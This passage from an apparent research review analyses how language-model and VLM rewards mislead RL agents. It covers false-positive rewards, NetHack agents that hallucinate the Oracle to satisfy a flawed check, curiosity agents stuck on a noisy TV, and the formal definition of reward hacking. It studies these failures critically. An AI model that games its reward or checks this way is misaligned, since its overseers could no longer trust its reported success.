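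A language reward reduces all of this to one number. A middling score can mean that the agent did half the job, or that it did the whole job but the model's confidence was low. Huang and colleagues argue that no single threshold separates the two cases. Neural networks also tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose a model scores cutting down the tree at 0.9, cutting down a fence at 0.6 and standing still at 0.1. An agent that finds the fence first gets two-thirds of the tree's reward for cutting it down, and training makes the agent more likely to do so again. Rewarding a partial match helps only if it is a step towards the complete one, as picking up the red ball is. Cutting down the fence brings the agent no closer to cutting down the tree.

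In the 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues describe how the most common score, the cosine similarity between embeddings, produces such rewards. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" would have very different results, but they share most of their words and their embeddings may be close together. Huang and colleagues call this state entanglement.

They call errors in handling the parts of an instruction "composition insensitivity". If the instruction is "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", the agent may get most of the total reward just for picking up the tool, and never learn to fix the machine. If it is "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", an agent that does the maintenance first may get the same score as one that follows the safe order. Negation is harder still, because adding "do not" reverses the goal but changes the instruction by only two words. Zheng and colleagues'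 word matching in NetHack failed for the same reason.

### Altered recordings and instructions

To measure these weaknesses, Huang and colleagues first adapted CLIP to each game, since its training images look nothing like game screens. They used about 80,000 pairs of recordings and instructions for MiniGrid and Crafter, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They then took correctly matched pairs and altered one half of each:

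| Alteration | Illustration | Should the score be low? |
|---|---|---|
| Play the recording backwards | climbing down a ladder becomes climbing up | yes |
| Negate the instruction | "do not climb down the ladder" | yes |
| Join two pairs and swap the order of one half | the agent takes the key first, the instruction puts the ladder first | yes |
| Join two pairs and cut the recording short | the agent only climbs the ladder, the instruction also asks for the key | yes |
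| Join two pairs and cut the instruction short | the agent does both, the instruction only asks for the ladder | debatable |

The models correctly gave low scores to recordings paired with unrelated instructions, but they gave high scores to the altered pairs in all three games, even though Huang and colleagues had included similar pairs in the training data as examples of mismatches. Negated instructions were a particular problem. Huang and colleagues count a high score as an error in every row of the table, which seems too strict for the last row, because an agent that climbs the ladder and then fetches the key has still followed the instruction to climb the ladder.

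Ordinary accuracy tests do not always reveal the problem. In Crafter, Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 for one model, meaning that only 2% of the pairs it accepted were mismatches, yet the agent trained with it did badly. The precision figure is doubtful, however, because the same line of their results gives a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.85. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so those two values imply a precision of about 0.76.

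Even a true precision of 0.98 would offer little protection, because it depends on how common correct behaviour is in the test. Suppose a model accepts 97% of correct recordings and 2% of incorrect ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 0.98. If an untrained agent fulfils the instruction in only one stretch of play out of 200, the precision during training is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.97}{0.005 \times 0.97 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 0.20,$$

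so four out of five rewards are false positives. Huang and colleagues give a different explanation, that the agent's behaviour during training differs from the expert recordings the model learned from. Both effects probably contribute.

Huang and colleagues also mapped where agents earned their rewards during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to grab a key and leave the room, it collected rewards across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. A falling agent passes close to places that the instructions mention, and a single image of it can resemble a jump. In the other games the camera moves, so they counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent reached the goal. Many rewards were false positives that came too early. In MiniGrid, the model also often failed to detect that the agent had reached the goal. They blame MiniGrid's abstract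 shapes, which look unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

### Three rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

These tests establish that false positives occur, but not how much they slow learning. The 2023 experiment addresses this with simulated rewards. Huang and colleagues took instructions from game forums for three rooms, called A1, A2 and B3. In A2, the player has to climb down to a conveyor belt, jump to a rope, get past a skull, fetch a key and return to a door near the start. The simulated reward read the agent's position and actions from the game, compared them with the correct ones for each sentence and paid out under one of three rules:

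- **Exact matches:** 1 for carrying out a sentence completely, in the right order.
- **Partial matches:** as above, plus 0.5 for carrying it out partly.
- **Any order:** partial matches count, and the agent can earn rewards for later sentences before it has carried out the earlier ones.

Another group of agents used a reward model that Huang and colleagues trained themselves. All the agents in the table below learned with PPO and the novelty bonus RND for 20 million frames, with ten random seeds per room. The score is the area under the learning curve, so an agent scores higher if it starts winning regularly sooner. The percentages are the share of runs that reached the goal at least once.

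| Reward added to PPO and RND | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 (100%) | 0.633 (100%) | 0.817 (100%) | 0.550 |
| Exact matches | 0.433 (100%) | 0.571 (100%) | 0.821 (100%) | 0.608 |
| Partial matches | 0.225 (50%) | 0.165 (70%) | 0.161 (100%) | 0.183 |
| Any order | 0.152 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0.051 |
| Trained reward model | 0.174 (40%) | 0 (0%) | 0.033 (10%) | 0.069 |

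Partial matches reduced the average score by two-thirds, and ignoring the order reduced it by more than 90%. The simulated reward never misread the screen, so poor training data or a weak image model can't explain these drops.

The average gain from exact matches comes entirely from A1, where they doubled the score. They made no difference in B3, and in A2 the agents learned significantly more slowly with them than without. Huang and colleagues also tried exact matches without RND, in A2 only. With this accurate language reward alone, the agent reached the goal in every run, while plain PPO never did. Its score of 0.287 was still less than half the 0.633 achieved with RND's novelty bonus in the same room. The main results list the 0.287 next to the three-room averages, but the proper comparison is with the RND score from A2.

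Huang and colleagues concede that agents with language rewards learned faster in A1, the easiest room. With partial matches, only half the runs did. If the other half scored zero, the successful runs must have averaged 0.45, since the overall score was 0.225. The reported spread between runs (0.229) fits such a split. RND alone learned slowly but reliably, scoring 0.201. Adding false positives therefore made the agent learn either twice as fast or not at all. In B3, every agent with partial matches eventually reached the goal, but their average score was only a fifth of RND's.

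The any-order agents in A2 got stuck at the door. The last sentence of the instructions sends the player through the door, which is close to the start, so the agents kept returning to it and earning the reward, though they couldn't open it without the key. Huang and colleagues had made sure that carrying out all the instructions would earn more reward than any partial match, so the optimal policy was still to fetch the key and leave. But the agents didn't reach the goal in 20 million frames, and RND's bonus wasn't enough to get them away from the door.

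The language rewards in this experiment were large. Huang and colleagues capped them at 1, the size of the game's largest reward, and gave both kinds of reward equal weight, so a partial match could earn half that much. By comparison, ELLA's bonus was 0.25 in a task with a maximum reward of 20. Smaller language rewards might have done less harm, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The result for the trained model is weaker evidence against language rewards in general, because it depends on how good that model was. Existing models performed poorly on the game's cartoon images, so Huang and colleagues built their own from several components and trained it on 5,000 short clips with descriptions. In its best version, a third of the matches it reported were wrong. Its recall of 80% and balanced accuracy of 70% imply that it accepted 40% of the mismatched clips. An agent rewarded by such a model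 could be expected to fail. Huang and colleagues respond that the problem lies in compressing behaviour into one number, whatever the model. The simulated rewards give this some support, since agents in A2 with simulated partial matches moved around the room in much the same way as agents with the trained model.

### The jump from the cliff

Learning with exact matches was slower in A2 even though there were no false positives. Huang and colleagues found the likely reason in maps of the agents' movements. The instructions are to go down a ladder and along a conveyor belt before jumping to a rope. The agent with only RND learned a shorter route, jumping from the cliff straight to the rope. Agents with the language reward earned extra for taking the ladder, so they had a reason to keep to the longer route.

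The jumping agent hadn't followed the instruction, so withholding the language reward was not a false negative. But the agent had completed the task, and more efficiently than the instruction suggested. Whether it did what the instructor wanted depends on why the instruction mentions the ladder. If the forum player was describing the route they knew, the jump is an improvement. If they mentioned the ladder because the jump often kills the player, or to teach a technique, the agent didn't do what they wanted, and the game's own reward encouraged the jump.

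In this experiment, the game sets the task and the text describes only one way to do it. Language rewards therefore do less harm when the instruction defines the task, as in BabyAI, where "Put the red ball next to the green key" specifies a result but not how to reach it. Huang and colleagues suggest that language rewards would work better if they drew on general advice, such as a manual, that covers nearly all good solutions. They also found that leaving intermediate steps out of the instructions did not significantly slow learning, but naming the places to go without saying what to do at each step made learning slower and less reliable.

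### Trained models against a novelty bonus

The 2024 paper used no simulated rewards in its main comparison. Huang and colleagues tested two reward models built on CLIP. One follows PixL2R and scores the latest image against the instruction. The other, ELLM-, is a variant of ELLM that scores changes over several images and uses a fixed list of expert instructions in place of a language model's suggestions. They compared both with DEIR, a novelty bonus. The scores combine success rates on all the subtasks:

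| Agent (all use PPO) | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 0.151 | 25.0 | 16.9 | −28% |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.6 | 19.8 | – |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| PixL2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.4 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 31.0 | 11.9 | −27% |

By themselves, both language rewards did worse than no added reward in every game. The most direct test of harm is adding them to DEIR, which in MiniGrid cut the score from 55.6 to 17.4 with PixL2R and to 31.0 with ELLM-. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge are too small to mean much. Agents trained on that game for eight million frames, and Huang and colleagues note that mastering it takes about a billion.

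Crafter is also a poor test of false positives because the instructions themselves held the agent back, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the agent a fixed sequence of instructions for mining a diamond, which didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Even a reward that accurately tracked whether the agent followed these instructions would have lowered the score.

The rule for collecting rewards also made errors more likely. In the printed algorithm, the agent receives the raw similarity score at every step until the scores for the current sentence total 2, then moves on to the next sentence. If unrelated behaviour scores 0.25 per step, eight steps of it count as carrying out the sentence. ELLM in its original form ignores scores below a threshold. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against rewarding agents with the unfiltered similarity score, but weaker evidence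 against more careful uses of the same models.

Huang and colleagues chose difficult games with sparse rewards and used a strong novelty bonus as the baseline. In easier tasks, such as room A1 or the short pieces of Montezuma's Revenge that Goyal and colleagues used with LEARN, an agent is likely to reach the goal before it settles into collecting rewards for false positives. Testing on hard tasks limits how far the results generalise, but it is reasonable because researchers add language rewards mainly where the goal is hard to reach by chance.

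### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Huang and colleagues found that false positive rewards lowered an agent's final score more than false negatives did. They wanted to correct what they saw as a common assumption, that language rewards fail mainly because models overlook successes. Their test used a simulated version of PixL2R that detected exactly when the agent had reached each subgoal. In the false negative version, they removed x% of the subgoal rewards. In the false positive version, they kept all the subgoal rewards and added one-off rewards of 0.1 at other places, covering x% of the map.

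The two versions are hard to compare, though, because x% of the subgoals and x% of the map are different amounts of error. In a hypothetical room with 20 subgoals worth 1 each and 400 other cells, an error rate of 10% removes two rewards worth 2 in total in one version, and adds forty rewards worth 4 in total in the other. Huang and colleagues are suitably cautious about their result, saying it is evidence that false negatives "may be less detrimental".

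The 2023 results support the same point, according to the appendix of the 2024 paper. RND without language rewards can be seen as the extreme case of false negatives, in which the agent never gets a reward for following the instructions. It still scored 0.550 on average, compared with 0.183 when the agent got every reward it had earned plus some for partial matches. This comparison is fairer, but it relies on RND. Plain PPO never got out of A2 without language rewards and always did with exact matches, so that agent failed completely when it missed every language reward. False negatives seem to be the lesser problem when the agent has another way of finding the goal, but they can be just as harmful when it doesn't.

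### The theoretical arguments

Each paper also offers a mathematical explanation of why false positives slow learning. In 2023, Huang and colleagues divided all policies into those that reach the goal (set $G$), those that partly follow the instruction but never reach the goal (set $L$), and the rest, which earn nothing. Let $P_G$, $P_L$ and $P_0$ be the probabilities that the current policy belongs to each, and $R_G$ and $R_L$ the average returns of the first two. The expected return is then

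$$Q = P_G R_G + P_L R_L .$$

In actor-critic methods, which include PPO, a second network estimates the return and the policy is updated in proportion to the estimate. Replacing $P_L$ with $1 - P_G - P_0$ gives an update of

$$Q\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s) = (1 - P_0)\,R_L\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s) + (R_G - R_L)\,P_G\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\nabla\pi(a \mid s)$ is the change in the network's parameters that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Huang and colleagues interpret the first term as a pull away from the goal and the second as a pull towards it, which weakens as false positives raise $R_L$.

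When an agent is rewarded for partly following an instruction, it can end up learning mostly from behaviour that fails. If it succeeds in 1% of episodes for a return of 1, and partly follows the instruction in 20% for a return of 0.3, then partial matches account for six-sevenths of its total return.

The formula doesn't prove this, however. The proof assumes that $G$ and $L$ don't overlap, that training starts from a policy drawn at random from all possible ones, and that the networks can represent a good policy. It also uses the same $Q$ for every action. Both terms therefore push in the same direction, and neither depends on whether the action leads to the goal. Averaged over the agent's choices, the updates even cancel out, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

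$$\sum_a Q\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s) = Q\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = Q\,\nabla 1 = 0 .$$

A reviewer objected to the second paper's version of this proof. Huang and colleagues now keep it in the appendix with a warning that it is "deprecated".

They replaced it with an argument based on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2021. In that framework, every state has a heuristic value $h(s)$, a guess at the highest return the agent can get from there. The agent learns from the reward and discount factor

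$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\beta)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \beta\gamma .$$

With a low $\beta$, the agent relies mostly on the heuristic and gives little weight to distant rewards. With $\beta = 1$ it is back to the original task. The heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state, some action justifies its value:

$$h(s) \le \max_a \big( r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \big).$$

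One false positive is enough to break this condition. Suppose an agent at the foot of a cliff can no longer reach the goal, but the heuristic there is 0.8. If the following states have a value of 0 and give no reward, the right-hand side is 0, which is less than 0.8.

Cheng and colleagues had shown that solving the altered task instead of the original one adds an error, the bias, of at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right] \right).$$

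$V^*$ and $\tilde V^*$ are the highest possible returns in the original and altered tasks. The first sum adds the underestimates along the path of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. That path doesn't change during training, so false negatives do limited harm. The second sum adds the overestimates along the path of the agent's own policy $\pi$. With a pessimistic heuristic, the second sum is never above zero. With false positives it can become positive, and the agent then learns to visit the overrated states more often, which makes the sum larger.

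This account explains the difference between the two errors more convincingly because it includes the agent's attraction to false positives. But it compares upper limits on the error, and a higher limit doesn't prove that learning is slower. It also leaves out the error that remains because the agent hasn't finished learning the altered task. False negatives also do harm here. A heuristic of 0 everywhere is pessimistic, but when $\beta$ is below 1, its only effect is to make the agent short-sighted.

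The link to language rewards is the weakest step. The framework requires a value for each state, but a language reward depends on what the agent has done so far. Huang and colleagues connect the two by setting $h(s) = A(s)\,V^*(s)$ for states that belong to the current instruction, where $A(s)$ compares the model's scores for the agent's behaviour with its scores for an expert's. They state that $A$ lies between 0 and 1. If so, $h$ can't exceed $V^*$, so the overestimates that the argument is about can't occur. Even if the model scored the agent above the expert, making $A$ greater than 1, the heuristic at the foot of the cliff would still be 0 because $V^*$ is 0 there.

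### Errors of newer judges

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used larger VLMs to rate videos. These models make fewer crude mistakes than the adapted CLIP models but still produce false positives and negatives. In examples from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held in the air above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot successfully pulled a drawer open. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies partly on a VLM's judgements, reports that the small model Qwen3-VL-4B too often judged failed attempts successful when it had to answer yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 produced far fewer false positives in 40 hand-labelled recordings.

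Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured how much ratings depend on the wording of the instruction. They took 2,390 recordings of real robots and wrote about nine versions of each instruction, such as "pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "after picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three language models discarded versions with a different meaning, and a check by human annotators found that they missed very few. The table gives the share of recordings that a model rated as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and as a success (4 or 5) under another:

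| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action reworded as a result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

When a model contradicts itself this way, at least one of its ratings is wrong. The figures are high partly because a single outlier among nine wordings counts as a contradiction. For GPT-5.1, a new wording reversed the original verdict only 4 to 10% of the time. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the problem. RoboReward was much more consistent, but the recordings come from the benchmark its developers built, which may favour it.

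Errors like these would matter less if they were random, since they would partly average out over many attempts. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found an error that training amplifies. They told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The starting policy opened it in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed and opened the upper drawer further instead. They then trained the policy on a VLM's rating of each attempt, or on the simulator's own check of whether the middle drawer was open:

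| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's check | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |

Success rose with all three rewards, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have noticed nothing wrong. Testing the reward model beforehand on all failures together wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the figure was only 54% for wrong-drawer failures. Those make up only about a sixth of all failures, so the figure for the rest must have been about 91%, which kept the overall figure high.

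Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when a penalty keeps it close to the starting one. Each outcome's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that successes score 0.70 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.65 and all other failures 0.20, and that $\tau$ is 0.5. Treating each outcome as if it always got its average score, successes rise from 17% to 31% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though the reward model ranks successes highest. An error therefore spreads if its score is above that of the behaviour it replaces, and it doesn't have to beat the correct behaviour.

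The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm. In 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained with the simulator's check and 24.2% for those trained with Robometer. Luo and colleagues also applied their rule to a different task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they used the rule to identify one of three cube arrangements as risky. After training with Robometer, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%. The rate did not rise in the other two.

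## Can rewards that each look sensible add up to the wrong behaviour?

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when each of its rewards looks sensible on its own. The clearest example comes from Motif, which rewards a NetHack agent for game messages that a language model prefers.

### The hallucinated Oracle

Without human demonstrations, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on finding the Oracle, which is more than five levels down. The agent trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward seemed to find it in about 30% of episodes, but Klissarov and colleagues saw from its play that it almost never left the first level.

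The agent had learned to complete the task by hallucinating. It stays alive for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It then kills the mold and eats the corpse. While the agent is hallucinating, monsters look like creatures from other parts of the game. The agent normally attacks monsters, but now it stays close to one without fighting, even if the monster attacks. If the agent survives long enough, the monster will look like the Oracle. The environment checks only whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it marks the task as complete.

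Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards that each lead to good behaviour on their own lead to bad behaviour when combined. Their evidence that Motif's reward is harmless on its own comes mostly from a different task, maximising the game's score, where the agent trained only on Motif's reward fought well and lived long. It killed its pet 33% of the time, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score, which rewards killing the pet. On the Oracle task, the agent trained only on the task reward never discovered the hallucination trick.

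But that agent hardly ever earned the task reward, so we can't tell from its behaviour what that reward encourages. The environment gives the same reward of 50 for a hallucinated Oracle as for the real one, and the first level is much safer than the sixth, so a better learner might find the trick with the task reward alone. If so, the flaw was in the task reward, and Motif's reward gave the agent the skills to exploit it. Two of the messages Motif rewards most highly are offers to eat a corpse.

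The weights of the two rewards fit this explanation. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1. Finding the Oracle was therefore worth 500, as much as 5,000 messages that each had a Motif reward of 1 before weighting. Motif's reward probably mattered most before the agent first found the Oracle.

The trick also depended on the wording of the language model's prompt. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and used the word "message" instead of "description". With the resulting reward, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The two prompts led to no significant difference in performance on the score task, so testing the rewards there would not have revealed the problem.

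The 30% therefore measures how often the agent satisfied the check. Since the agent almost never left the first level, it must have been hallucinating in nearly all of its successes. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the task, in which success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. The agent trained with both rewards still succeeded, but less often. The flawed check also makes other comparisons on the Oracle task hard to interpret. ONI, which learns its reward during play, scored lower than Motif, but that may only mean that its agents hallucinated less often.

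### When the second-best behaviour wins

Adding two rewards can also change which policy is best, even if the agent learns perfectly. Here is an invented example with three policies:

| Policy | Intrinsic return | Task return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Seek the Oracle | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploit the check | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The best policy is to survive under the intrinsic reward alone and to seek the Oracle under the task reward alone. A researcher who trained one agent on each reward would see nothing wrong with either. But exploiting the check is second best under each reward and becomes the best policy when the two are added together.

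Changing the weights helps only if the change is large. If the intrinsic reward has weight $w$, exploiting the check earns more reward than seeking the Oracle when $4w + 3 > w + 4$, and more than surviving when $4w + 3 > 5w$. Exploiting the check therefore earns the most reward for any $w$ between 1/3 and 3.

In the table, the task reward alone is higher for the intended behaviour, so a better way of adding the intrinsic reward would solve the problem. In the real NetHack case, the task reward may itself be higher for hallucinating, and then only a better check would help.

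### Rewarding the means

Klissarov and colleagues compare Motif's reward to a value function, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still get from a state. Rewarding the agent for opening doors, for example, makes learning easier but treats a means as an end.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go with an example that has three states. In the waiting state, the agent earns 0 per step and moves on with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then reaches an intermediate state, which costs 1 per step, and can either stay there or continue to the goal. The goal pays a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the waiting state. An agent that always moves on has an average reward per step of

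$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.97. Now suppose a designer replaces the penalty for the intermediate state with a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because the agent has to pass through that state. Always moving on then earns an average of 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever, which has the lowest possible return under the original reward.

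Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of reward and value causes this failure if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The theorem covers only their example, but they identify two features that should make other environments vulnerable: the agent can't reach the goal often, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful but earns little by itself. They cite a 2018 study of Montezuma's Revenge in which an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung because completing the level would have ended the game and its rewards.

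Something similar happened with Motif when Klissarov and colleagues stopped reducing the reward for repeated messages. The language model favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which is a good strategy in NetHack. But the score task lacked the actions needed to use them, so the agent got stuck in endless loops.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards changes in potential. An agent earns a reward once for climbing to the top rung. With a discount factor of 0.99, it then receives a penalty equal to 1% of that rung's potential for each step it stays there.

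### The noisy television

Novelty bonuses also look sensible, because an agent that hasn't found the goal should try places it hasn't been. Many curiosity methods reward the agent when a network fails to predict what it will see next. As the network learns how the environment works, the bonus for familiar places falls. But if the agent finds a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button, the network can never predict the next picture, so the bonus stays high.

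Suppose there are eight equally likely channels, and the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. Even a perfect network can only give each channel a probability of 1/8, so the expected bonus is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{8} \tfrac{1}{8}\ln \tfrac{1}{8} = \ln 8 \approx 2.08 .$$

This quantity is the entropy of the outcome, which doesn't shrink with experience. The agent can earn 2.08 for every press of the button, while the bonus for exploring the rest of the building falls towards zero.

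*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a simulated nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the goal, and with one it usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The study found no such distraction in ordinary games, so the problem depends on how much randomness the environment contains.

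*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) explains the failure by distinguishing information from useful information. Exploring an empty part of a maze is useful because it leaves a smaller area to search. Knowing which channel came up doesn't help the agent earn more task reward, but the agent receives the bonus in both cases.

One remedy, proposed by Schmidhuber, is to reward a fall in the prediction error, so the agent gets no reward for watching the television once the network has learned all it can. Another is to predict only those features of the image that the agent can affect. This filters out a television that changes by itself, but not one that the agent can control with a remote.

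That weakness motivated RND, which trains its network to reproduce a fixed function of the current observation. That function has no randomness, so each of the eight channels eventually becomes familiar. But a television that never ran out of new pictures could still keep the bonus high. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) instead compares each observation with those the agent remembers from the same episode, and gives a bonus only if the new observation would take many steps to reach from the remembered ones. A new channel is only one step away, so it gets no bonus.

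### Novelty in words

Measuring novelty over language, as Mu and colleagues did, removes the distraction if whoever, or whatever, writes the descriptions leaves out the random details. If every press produces the message "you change the channel", the message soon becomes familiar, whatever the screen shows. But if the message also names the programme, the agent can collect new descriptions by pressing the button.

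NetHack's messages contain such details. Klissarov and colleagues' lists include "$ - 2 gold pieces." and "$ - 3 gold pieces." A program that counts exact messages would treat these as different events. A hallucinating player could also see random monster names in the messages, so fighting one monster could produce a series of messages that each appear new.

Motif's penalty for repetition limits the damage, but only for each message separately. However often the same message appears in an episode, its total reward can't exceed

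$$1 + \frac{1}{2^3} + \frac{1}{3^3} + \dots \approx 1.20$$

times the first reward. Twenty versions of the message, with different numbers or names, could earn up to 24 times the first reward.

### When one reward can replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the general problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

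$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then improves the second return and worsens the first. In the invented NetHack table, the task reward and the sum are a hackable pair, because switching from seeking the Oracle to exploiting the check raises the sum from 5 to 7 and lowers the task return from 4 to 3. A pair is unhackable if no such policies exist, even if some policies have equal returns.

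Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the pair of reward functions (the robot's and the owner's) is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns the robot more than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the other two. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. To increase its reward, the robot must clean at least one more rewarded room, which is worth as much to the owner as the kitchen it might neglect.

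This holds only if the robot decides for certain which rooms to clean. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, gives a reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always gives a reward of only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. The pair is now hackable, because the option with the higher reward is worth less to the owner.

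Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that act with some randomness, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,N^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $N^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. When the agent can adjust its probabilities freely, it can shift these visits slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards agree on all such shifts, at least one of them raises one return and lowers the other.

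The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a small distance of the best, but not for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, and any reward function, there is another useful reward function that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to the first.

### What this implies for auxiliary rewards

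Neural-network policies choose actions with adjustable probabilities, so the stricter result applies. If $R$ is the task reward and $F$ is an auxiliary reward, then $R$ and $R + F$ are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Preserving the best policy is not enough, because ELLA's bonuses can preserve it and still rank some failures above slow successes.

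Reducing the bonus doesn't make the pair unhackable, but it limits the harm. If policy $\pi$ has a higher total return than $\pi'$, then

$$J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi) < J_F(\pi) - J_F(\pi').$$

Switching to $\pi$ therefore loses less task return than it gains in auxiliary return. If an agent's auxiliary return is always between 0 and 0.5, a switch that raises its total return can lower its task return by at most 0.5.

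The theorem does not apply to potential-based shaping because such shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes. If the intrinsic returns in the invented table were all 2, the sums would be 2, 6 and 5, and seeking the Oracle would be the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an added reward preserves the ranking of policies for every possible task reward exactly when all policies are optimal under the added reward alone.

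A designer with one particular task in mind has slightly more freedom. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and changes that average out over the possible next states. The last two don't give the agent intermediate guidance, so potential-based shaping is the only useful option for a designer who wants to guarantee that the ranking of all policies stays the same.

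Lidayan and colleagues extend this option to novelty. They let the potential $\phi$ depend on everything the agent has experienced in training, $h_t$:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

The potential could be the number of different states the agent has visited. If it never falls and has an upper limit, it eventually stops rising. Every action, including changing the channel, then earns the same small penalty, so the agent has no reason to stay at the television. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a bonus can't change which policy is best once training has converged, but they treat training as one continuous stream of experience. If the learning algorithm ignores everything after the end of an episode, the constant penalty per step gives the agent a reason to end episodes early.

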